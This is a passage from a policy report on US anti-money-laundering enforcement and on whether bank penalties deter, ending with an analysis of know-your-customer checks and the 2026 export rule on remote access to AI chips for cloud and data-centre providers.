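None of these was a money-laundering case. Glencore was penalized for bribery and manipulating oil prices, and the other two cases concerned fraud. The cost of Glencore's monitorship supports the department's complaint that monitors are expensive. But Gallo, Lynch and Tomy found that violations fell only while monitors were on site, so ending a monitorship early may also shorten its benefit.

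The monitors at TD Bank and Binance stayed in place. TD Bank's monitor fitted the new policy well because the memo treats crimes committed under a regulator's supervision as a reason to impose one. Binance was negotiating in September 2025 to drop the Justice Department's monitor, but a year later the monitor was still in place and, as Daodu reported, prosecutors were investigating the exchange over Iran. Earlier, in May 2026, the Treasury had asked Binance for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

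Corporate cases of all kinds became less common in 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74, down from 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023, and found that the government also recovered less money. The count includes cases that prosecutors publicly declined to bring, so it is only a rough measure of how strict the department was.

### Company owners and abandoned rules

The Treasury pulled back most clearly on shell companies, like those the jewellery network used at TD Bank. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they only have to name their non-American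 owners. A foreign criminal can therefore avoid reporting by setting up an American company.

Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the ownership database for their own customer checks. They must still ask business customers who owns them, but they have lost a federal record to check the answers against.

FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on customer checks would also end the requirement that banks identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). FinCEN had already granted this relief as an exception. The proposal would not only loosen the rules, since it would also specify what banks must collect about each owner and confirm that they may ask for more.

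FinCEN also delayed or dropped several rules that had never taken effect:

- Investment advisers were due to begin running AML programmes in January 2026. FinCEN proposed waiting until 2028, and the delay cleared White House review, Bloomberg Tax's *Anti-Money Laundering Rule Delay Plan Clears White House Review* (2025) reported.
- In October 2026 FinCEN scrapped a proposal aimed at mixers, services that hide where cryptocurrency came from. It also dropped a 2020 proposal on wallets that people control without an exchange, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda, according to Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*.
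- In November it withdrew another 2020 proposal, which would have made financial firms collect and pass on customers' details for much smaller payments across the border. The rule would have covered cryptocurrency too, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

Withdrawing the cross-border proposal left existing duties unchanged. The proposal had been unfinished for six years, including the whole of the Biden administration, so its withdrawal is weaker evidence of the change of government's effect than the ownership exemption is.

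### When a weak programme would merit a penalty

The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 could matter more to banks than any of these, because it would change when supervisors may punish them. A bank that never established an adequate AML programme could still face a penalty. If a bank had established one but maintained it badly, regulators would generally act only over a "significant or systemic failure", according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The Federal Reserve's matching proposal would steer examiners away from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" problems.

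TD Bank's monitoring gap would easily have counted as systemic under the new standard. The standard is more worrying when a bank's problems are at an earlier stage, because its higher threshold for action would give a hesitant supervisor another reason to treat each problem as isolated, as the OCC did for years at HSBC. The 1986 law on mandatory orders would remain in force, but the OCC has found ways around it before.

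Under the framework that FinCEN (2026) proposed, supervisors would also have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking significant action. This could restrain supervisors, but Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* suggests that FinCEN might instead add its own penalty to more of their cases. These programme rules were still proposals in late October 2026.

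Regulators can also ease enforcement by lifting orders against individual banks. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve ended an enforcement action over money-laundering concerns against United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank with about $1 billion in assets. *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the bank had recently switched to a national charter, a move Senator Elizabeth Warren sharply criticised. Such a switch makes the OCC the bank's main supervisor, as it did for HSBC's American subsidiary in 2004. The order may have ended because the bank had repaired its controls, so this case is weak evidence of political leniency. TD Bank's much harsher asset cap remained in place.

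### The case for doing less, and the exception for Iran

The administration argues that the old system rewarded paperwork over results, with banks spending heavily on documents and reports that helped nobody while examiners criticised minor lapses. Small banks felt the cost most, because even a bank with a few branches needs a compliance officer, monitoring software and independent tests. FinCEN (2026) said its April proposal would reduce the burden and judge banks more consistently on whether their programmes were effective.

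This argument has some merit, because a few well-chosen alerts might catch more crime than thousands that overstretched staff cannot review properly. But it depends on banks judging their own risks honestly, and TD Bank's managers rejected new monitoring rules largely to save money.

The administration wanted to move effort towards cartels and hostile states, and in 2026 it acted more harshly against them. It pursued Iran's financial networks through Operation Economic Outcast, and FinCEN proposed banning transfers involving agents of the A7 network, which PolicyRisk's *FinCEN Keeps Money Laundering Forms Unchanged and Dull* links to Russia and Iran. In September FinCEN renewed an order requiring money-transfer and similar businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000, well below the usual threshold. But it narrowed even this order, dropping the counties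 covered in California and Arizona and limiting coverage in Texas and New Mexico to particular postcodes.

Firms outside these priorities could still face large penalties. The fine on UBS Financial Services in August 2026 was FinCEN's largest against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

Concentrating on cartels and Iran also has a practical limit, because a bank rarely knows in advance which customers are linked to them. Banks would find those customers through the same ordinary identity checks and monitoring that the administration wants to make less burdensome.

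## Whether large penalties changed behaviour

The American retreat since 2025 does more harm if the earlier large penalties were working. Some changes in behaviour are easier to measure than others. Researchers can count compliance staff, spending and suspicious activity reports (SARs), but they see repeat violations only if someone discovers them. They learn how rival firms reacted mainly from internal messages that come out when the authorities catch one of those firms too. Nobody can directly measure how much money criminals launder.

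### When a penalty deters

Economists usually start from a condition that Gary Becker set out in 1968. A firm that cares only about money will obey the law if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the law:

chance of paying × penalty > gain

Suppose a bank can gain $500 million by neglecting its controls, from saved wages and fees from customers it should have refused, and has a 20% chance of having to pay a penalty. A $1 billion fine would be twice the gain, but the bank would still make $300 million on average. Neglect would lose money on average only if the penalty exceeded $2.5 billion, because 20% of $2.5 billion is $500 million.

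Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the chance of punishment at which a firm would break even. Binance made $1.6 billion from American users and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, so an exchange that copied it could expect to profit if the risk was below about 37%. Danske earned roughly $270 million from its non-resident customers and forfeited $2.06 billion, so its break-even chance was about 13%. Binance's 37% is probably too low, since its American traders also helped it win customers elsewhere. Nobody can calculate the actual risk of punishment without knowing how many firms neglect their controls and go unpunished, and that number is unknown.

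Delay weakens a penalty because the firm can invest the gain in the meantime. At a return of 8% a year, a penalty imposed ten years after the gain must be about $5.4 billion to deter as much as an immediate penalty of $2.5 billion. A ten-year delay is realistic, since TD Bank's software was already leaving most domestic payments unmonitored in about 2011 and the bank pleaded guilty in 2024.

Shareholders pay the fine, but managers decide how much to spend on compliance. An executive who owns 0.01% of a bank's shares might earn an extra $1 million in bonuses by holding down compliance costs. If the bank later pays a $3 billion fine, the executive loses $300,000, or nothing if they have already sold the shares. Doubling the fine would still leave the executive ahead. Taking back the bonus would remove the gain at much lower cost to everyone else.

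### How large the fines were

The table compares the main payments with a year's profit from the banks' accounts. It leaves out Binance, which does not publish comparable accounts.

| Bank | Payment | One year's profit | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | $1.92 billion | $16.8 billion (2011) | 11% |
| Danske Bank, 2022 | $2.06 billion | 12.9 billion kroner, about $1.8 billion (2021) | About 110% |
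| TD Bank, 2024 | $3.09 billion | $2.3 billion, American business only (2023) | 134% |
| Bank of America, 2026 | $1.21 billion | $27.1 billion (2024) | 4.5% |

The percentages depend on the profit figure used. Toronto-Dominion, TD Bank's Canadian parent, earned about 10.8 billion Canadian dollars in 2023, so the payment was about 39% of the whole group's profit. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) puts HSBC's payment at 8.7% of the bank's profit before tax and 1.4% of its market value.

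Bank of America, the second-largest American bank, is the most recent case. In October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty and credited $750 million of it to the OCC's fine, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The Treasury's sanctions office added $11.6 million. The bank admitted wilfully breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, including some linked to Chinese laundering networks, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026).

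*US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) ranks the penalty as the Treasury's third largest, after those against Binance and TD Bank, but Bank of America earns that much in about 16 days.

A bank's profit shows how easily it can pay a fine, but not whether the fine outweighs the gain from neglecting controls. A fine worth 16 days' profit could still deter if neglecting the controls saved little and the bank expected to be caught. Authorities rarely publish an estimate of the gain, so outsiders can seldom check whether a penalty meets Becker's condition.

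### What shareholders lost

Taxpayers bear part of the cost of some penalties. *Financial penalties and bank performance* (Köster and Pelster, 2017) examined 671 penalties imposed on 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Larger penalties were associated with lower pre-tax profits, but the paper found no relationship with after-tax profits, because banks could deduct certain penalties from their taxable income. A bank that pays tax at 25% and can deduct a $1 billion penalty loses $750 million after tax.

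In Europe, by contrast, penalties did reduce banks' profits after tax, according to the same pair's *Financial penalties and the systemic risk of banks* (2017). They found no significant link between penalties and how much risk banks took. But they warned that ordinary measures of risk can miss a bank's willingness to break the law, so the lack of a link is weak evidence about banks' laundering controls.

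Other researchers have used event studies, which compare how a bank's shares moved when a penalty became public with how they would have been expected to move given the wider market, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. Brož (2024), in *The impact of announcements of regulatory and law enforcement penalties*, studied nearly 600 penalties on banks operating in the United States from 2000 to 2022. The banks' shares did better than expected on the day the penalties were announced.

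Flore, Degryse and colleagues (2021), in *Forgive me all my sins*, found the same pattern at the 25 largest global financial institutions, which paid more than $285 billion in legal penalties between 2005 and 2015. The institutions' shares rose when penalties were announced, and investors judged them less likely to default. The researchers explain this by arguing that a settlement ends uncertainty. The banks had generally anticipated the cost in their accounts before the announcement, which supports this view.

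Köster and Pelster offered another explanation, that investors were pleased the penalty was smaller than the profit from the misconduct. Both could be true. Either way, a rise in the share price on the day does not mean the penalty cost shareholders nothing, because the shares may have fallen earlier, when the investigation became known.

An earlier study, *Effects of Illegal Behavior on the Financial Performance of US Banking Institutions* (2013), found the opposite. It covered 128 listed banks that faced enforcement actions over 20 years and found a significant fall in their shares. The study selected banks by enforcement action rather than by fine, and investors may worry more about an order that restricts a bank's business than about a payment they already expect.

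The market's reaction also depends on whom the misconduct hurt. In Britain, Armour, Mayer and Polo found in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* that share-price losses were on average nine times the fine. But these extra losses occurred only when the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors. Most victims of laundering have no dealings with the bank, and savers have little reason to leave when a drug gang uses their branch, so share-price losses probably add much less to an anti-money-laundering (AML) penalty.

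Investors did react badly in September 2020, when journalists reported on the FinCEN Files, a leak of more than 2,500 documents, many of them suspicious activity reports. Bank shares fell significantly in the following days, according to *The effect of the FinCEN leak on banks* (Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl, 2022). The leak revealed suspicious business to investors, whereas a settlement often sets a penalty for misconduct that is already public. Exposure may therefore put more pressure on a bank than the fine that follows, although none of these studies shows whether managers then changed their controls.

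### More staff and fewer small banks

The clearest change after 2012 was in compliance spending. Ağca and colleagues report that by 2013 JPMorgan had added 4,000 compliance employees and HSBC 3,000. JPMorgan raised its annual spending on regulation and compliance by $1 billion, and Citibank raised its by $2 billion. Those sums cover all kinds of regulation, and banks also faced new rules after the financial crisis, so AML penalties can explain only part of the increase. Supervisors had also ordered much of the compliance work at HSBC, as they later did at TD Bank.

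The best evidence about banks that had not been fined comes from the same researchers' comparison of American counties before and after 2012. Enforcement became tougher that year. FinCEN set up a separate enforcement division, and regulators began requiring firms to admit wrongdoing. HSBC paid its record penalty, and a regional bank, First Bank of Delaware, lost its charter over AML failures. About half of AML enforcement actions carried a fine from 2002 to 2011, compared with about 90% from 2012 to 2015.

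Ağca and colleagues expected this pressure to be greatest in counties that the White House had designated as drug-trafficking areas. They compared changes in those counties with changes elsewhere, using data on nearly 8,000 banks from 2010 to 2016. Small banks cut back in the drug-trafficking areas while large banks expanded, and the total number of branches stayed about the same. Large banks also made 14% more small-business loans of a kind that federal law encourages, but total lending in those counties barely changed.

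Cost is the most likely reason. AML compliance cost small banks 0.83% of their assets but large banks only 0.08%, according to an industry survey cited in the study. A small bank near the Mexican border may have decided that revenue from its honest customers there no longer covered the cost of checking everyone.

The study gives good evidence that tougher enforcement also affected banks that were not punished. Its evidence of deterrence is much weaker, because leaving a risky area, as HSBC also did, does not make a bank better at spotting criminals. No one can separate the effect of HSBC's penalty from the effects of the other changes in 2012.

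### Why more reports can be a bad sign

*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that banks filed about 840,000 suspicious activity reports in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019. The increase may reflect greater diligence, but the paper found that a high number of reports can also mean that a bank attracts more criminals.

In one model, a bank chooses how strictly to report suspicious transactions. Strict reporting lowers the risk of a fine but drives away customers who want to move dirty money. A bank with weak profits has more reason to be lax. Criminals then choose that bank, and so much suspicious money arrives that even its lax staff file more reports.

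The researchers tested this by comparing changes in the number of reports per person between counties in the same state and year. Banks filed more reports when they faced stronger competition, earned lower profits or had less capital. An increase of one standard deviation in the concentration of local deposits, which means weaker competition, was associated with 11% to 16% fewer reports. An increase of one standard deviation in a bank's ratio of equity to assets was associated with about 4% fewer.

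Crime could have caused both the low profits and the reports, so the researchers also looked at a source of money unrelated to local crime. Shale gas production brought unexpected deposits to some banks, which could use the money at branches in other states. Fewer reports then came from counties served by those banks. The results also held after the researchers accounted for local crime, which they measured using reports from casinos and money-transfer firms.

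Higher numbers of suspicious activity reports (SARs) also predicted later violations by banks. A regulator that only counted SARs could therefore mistake a bank popular with launderers for a diligent one. Very large fines may make banks less careful. Köster and Pelster suggested that a penalty might push managers who are missing their profit targets into riskier business, and Gao and colleagues found that banks under pressure to meet such targets do become more lax.

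### Repeat offenders and their rivals

In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's recent significant corporate criminal settlements were with companies that had settled with it before. In *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, Monaco (2021) asked whether repeated settlements taught companies to treat fines as a cost of doing business. She also told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record, including unrelated offences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which speaks for business, objected that the new policies did not appear to be supported by data.

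Monaco's figure covers every kind of corporate crime, and it measures how many settling companies had settled before, not how many offenders offend again. If 15 of the 100 companies that settle in a year have settled before, they could be 1.5% of 1,000 companies with past settlements, or 30% of 50. Some companies may also settle repeatedly because they have more employees who might break the law, or because prosecutors watch them more closely after the first case. The figure shows that settlements often fail to prevent another offence, but not that they usually fail.

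No one has published a rate of repeat penalties for AML cases alone, but several of the best-known firms have been punished more than once, including Standard Chartered, MoneyGram and TD Bank. One of HSBC's later penalties was also for AML failures. The clearest example is UBS Financial Services, because its second penalty was largely for failing to make the changes it had promised after the first.

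According to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026), the firm did not change its system for monitoring foreign-currency payments until 2021, three years after its promise, and the new system did not work properly until 2023. Over four years, the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion. At one stage staff relied on a spreadsheet with faulty code. Its leaders knew about the delay but did not tell FinCEN. The first penalty plainly had not made the repairs urgent, and the second was more than eight times as large.

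The FinCEN Files suggest that some banks continued to profit from risky customers after American fines. OCCRP's *Global Banks Defy U.S. Crackdowns By Serving Oligarchs, Criminals, and Terrorists* (2020) named JPMorgan, HSBC, Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon as examples. The leaked files were only a small part of what banks had reported, so they cannot show how common this was or whether the fines reduced it.

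Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury official, predicted that HSBC's payment and the bad publicity would push other banks to check their controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. Some may have done so, but twelve years later the OCC (2024) ordered Bank of America to fix its AML programme, citing late SARs and the bank's failure to correct a known weakness in its customer checks. The order came ten weeks after TD Bank's plea, so the failures can't show whether TD's penalty deterred anyone.

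TD Bank staff had studied a competitor's settlement but did not change their monitoring. These cases show that penalties failed to deter some large banks, but not how many other banks improved.

The yearly total of fines is an even poorer guide to whether behaviour changed. *Surging Regulatory Fines* (Moore, 2025) reported that regulators worldwide imposed $1.23 billion in financial-crime fines in the first half of 2025, 417% more than a year earlier. The figure comes from Fenergo, which sells compliance software. The exchange OKX agreed to pay $504 million, equal to about 41% of that total, so one case can create or erase a trend. Most of the misconduct had also happened years before the fines.

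### Whether criminals launder less

If penalties made laundering harder, launderers should charge criminals more for their services. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence at length and found no sign that laundering was declining or becoming more expensive, according to a summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). They did find that suspicious activity reports (SARs) often help investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals.

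Ağca and colleagues found no effect of tougher enforcement on local crime either. Their data covered offences such as murder, robbery and theft. A drug gang that has more trouble moving its profits might not commit fewer of these, so the result does not rule out an effect on laundering.

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the most pessimistic estimate, concluding that AML policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind it. Authorities recover about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals generate each year. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times what authorities recover, and penalties cost them another $8 billion.

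All these totals are rough, and Pol acknowledged that the data were poorly validated and the findings could not be definitive. The amount of criminal money is especially uncertain. *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) quotes a United Nations estimate that between $800 billion and $2 trillion is laundered each year. $3 billion would be between 0.15% and 0.4% of that amount, which is up to four times Pol's share but still tiny.

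A more serious objection is that seized money is only one benefit of AML controls. If a SAR helps convict a trafficker but the authorities recover no money, Pol's calculation does not count it. The calculation also omits crimes that people never commit because they cannot safely use the proceeds. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol called the share of criminal money seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

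Pol's estimate is a good reason to doubt that AML controls take much money from criminals. But it does not show what larger penalties achieve, because it covers the whole system, including banks that complied. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, concluded more cautiously that the American system is expensive and seems far from effective, but that its results are hard to measure.

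### Raising the chance of punishment

Authorities can also deter by catching more offenders. In the example of the bank that gains $500 million, raising the chance of punishment from 20% to 40% halves the penalty needed, to $1.25 billion. Catching the bank sooner would also help, by reducing both its gain and the delay before the penalty.

Employees can help because they often know about failures years before prosecutors do. A law that took effect in January 2021 expanded rewards for people who report BSA violations but did not guarantee a minimum payment. A second law, in December 2022, entitled eligible whistleblowers to at least 10% of the money the government collects. It also created a fund for the awards and extended them to sanctions violations, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). Ten per cent of the $757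 million that FinCEN collected from TD Bank would be about $76 million, enough to compensate for a lost career in banking.

FinCEN's whistleblower programme has so far produced tips but no published awards. FinCEN proposed detailed rules only in the spring of 2026, and its *Program Updates* listed no final rule or award in late November. Meanwhile, FinCEN has asked for tips about fraud and Iran, and has translated the Iran appeal into languages including Farsi, Arabic and Mandarin.

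FinCEN expects to receive about 250 new tips a year within three years of its proposed whistleblower rule taking effect, plus 150 that add to earlier tips, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Increase Whistleblower Incentives* (2026). Not all of them would tell the government something it would otherwise have missed. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026) reports that around 20% of the tips FinCEN received between 2021 and February 2025 had also gone to other whistleblower programmes. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says it has never received more AML and sanctions tips, though it has a commercial interest in promoting the programme.

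A tip helps only if someone acts on it. Howard Wilkinson reported customers of Danske's Estonian branch to head office, but the bank kept many of them for more than a year. A whistleblower reward gives an employee like him a reason to go to the authorities instead. But more information would not have been enough at Riggs and HSBC, because the OCC already knew about the weaknesses there and let them continue.

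Whistleblower awards also depend on penalties, because each award is a share of what the government collects. If agencies bring fewer cases or settle for less, employees have less reason to risk coming forward.

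## What enforcing customer checks on AI computing would require

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies rather than buy them. A cloud company is in a similar position to a bank because it knows who is paying and how much they use, and it can cut them off. Researchers have proposed making these companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required some data centres to investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners. Many banks neglected a similar duty while they faced little risk of punishment.

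### A proposal borrowed from banking

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed KYC checks for anyone who rents large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could rent them.

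Under the proposal, a provider would check any customer whose total computing operations approached a set threshold. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would leave time for the checks, and the provider would cut off any customer who crossed the threshold without passing them.

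Most of the checks resemble those in the Bank Secrecy Act. The provider would verify the customer company, its directors and its real owners, ask what the compute was for, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report high-risk customers to the government, much as a bank files a suspicious activity report. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

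Egan and Heim also drew a lesson about enforcement from banking. Regulators did not enforce the BSA's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. The penalty was small, which suggests that banks reacted mainly to learning that the law would be enforced. But more reports do not always mean better checks, and some customers responded by hiding their transactions more carefully.

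The proposal's weakest point is that a provider can hardly verify a customer's stated purpose. Training a model and running one both use many chips, and some cloud services are built so that the provider cannot see the customer's data. The provider would have to infer the purpose from how the customer's chips are connected and how long they run. Egan and Heim also expected FinCEN's register of company owners to help expose shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it.

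### Rules that stalled

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, proposed a similar rule. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The identity checks came from an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI reports came from one President Biden signed in 2023. In January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the AI reports.

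Congress has considered restricting remote access directly. A House bill of July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that it would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and that a cloud company can monitor a customer's use and stop it at any time. A different bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control remote access. The House passed it in September 2024 and passed a new version in January 2026.

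According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even though nobody could ship those chips to China without a licence.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 narrowed this gap slightly. It warned that a cloud company might be helping a customer break the law if the customer trained a restricted model and then exported it. Its guidance told providers to ask customers about their plans (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*,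 2025).

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips instead of the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case, and has exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

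If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips are sold, its owner or operator must get a licence then. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who took no part in the original export, and the chips remain controlled when they are built into foreign equipment.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce can penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

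In one way the rule goes further than Egan and Heim proposed. It covers every company based in China that uses enough compute, while they wanted to refuse compute only to companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted foreign organisations. But the rule does much less to oversee AI development in general. None of its main provisions requires providers to identify all large customers or send the government anything like a SAR. It also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered such a company.

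According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That could mean strong political support for enforcement, but it could also leave BIS enforcing a rule it would have written differently.

### How many chips the threshold allows

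The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The table shows the TPP of three Nvidia chips, calculated from the company's published speeds.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
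|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 bits | 15,832 | About 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 bits | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred B300 chips fit into three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands of chips, so the 200-chip threshold covers fairly small customers.

TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counted total operations. A customer can therefore stay just below BIS's limit and keep the chips running. Suppose it rents 200 B300s for a year and runs them at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, which is 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

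200 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

Researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a customer below the limit could do well over half of that training in a year. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing.

Bank customers evade the $10,000 reporting rule by splitting up their cash, and a compute customer could try to split up its rentals in a similar way. BIS partly guards against this by adding together "linked data centres", which share work and data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count the sites together. A customer who rented 150 B300s from each of two unrelated companies might still escape notice.

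Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a cash deposit, because the chips need very fast connections to one another. Egan and Heim also suggested that providers compare customer lists, using a method that reveals only the names they share. Competition law might restrict this, although American authorities have accepted a similar exchange of information about cyber threats.

### "Knowledge" and the 90-day deadline

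In export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre would struggle to deny knowledge if it ignored its own records of a customer's Chinese parent company, as Binance ignored signs that customers were American.

It is unclear whether BIS could punish an honest but careless provider for poor checks alone. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership thoroughly, but the licence requirement still depends on what the provider knew. Under the BSA, running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme is itself an offence. A law requiring customer checks on AI computing would need a similar offence, or providers would gain by asking few questions.

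Data centres that already served the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Any data centre without one by then, even if it has applied, must stop the service or "face future export restrictions", so a slow decision by BIS could punish an operator that applied promptly. The public can comment until 19 January.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. A provider that relied on the agency's 2009 and 2014 statements would have a reasonable defence against punishment for past rentals.

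### What BIS can do to an offender

BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal transaction, or a fixed sum adjusted for inflation if that is higher. It can also ban the company from receiving American exports. Prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation.

In February 2026, BIS imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The company agreed to pay $252.5 million for illegally shipping about $126 million of equipment to China, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). It must also carry out two internal audits and certify the results. BIS said the managers responsible had left the company. A three-year export ban will take effect only if the company breaks the settlement, according to Mondaq.

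Most offenders pay far less than the maximum. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million in sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group (Morales, 2026). Kharon lists three other settlements in early 2026 of roughly $1.5 million each. Companies can also reduce a penalty by promptly reporting their own violations (Mondaq, 2026).

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in November that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration and that prosecutors had charged 17 people with smuggling chips. They gave no penalty totals. The Applied Materials fine was about 170 times as large as each of the $1.5 million settlements, so one or two cases could account for most of the increase.

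BIS has few people to watch data centres abroad. In 2023 a single BIS officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region where smugglers were known to operate. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that penalties were rising while government training for exporters had slowed. Large cloud companies can hire lawyers to interpret a new rule, but a small data-centre operator may break it by mistake.

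### The maximum fine and a $45 billion contract

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the data-centre company Nscale signed a compute agreement worth $45 billion, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026). The agreement shows how much a single customer can be worth, though nobody has accused either company of wrongdoing over it. The Applied Materials fine equals about half of 1% of the agreement's value. If the agreement ran for five years, Nscale would take in the amount of the fine every ten days.

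But if BIS treated an illegal contract of that size as one transaction, it could in theory demand up to $90 billion, the legal maximum. No provider could pay that, just as Binance could not have paid its own legal maximum.

The break-even calculation used for the banks is more useful for smaller deals. The gain is the provider's profit margin on the sale, and the fine is a multiple of the sale's value.

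| Fine | Break-even chance at a 20% margin | Break-even chance at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the sale, as at Applied Materials | 10% | 25% |
| Half the sale, as at Bosch | 40% | 100% |

At a 50% margin, a fine of half the sale would only take back the profit, even if BIS caught every offender.

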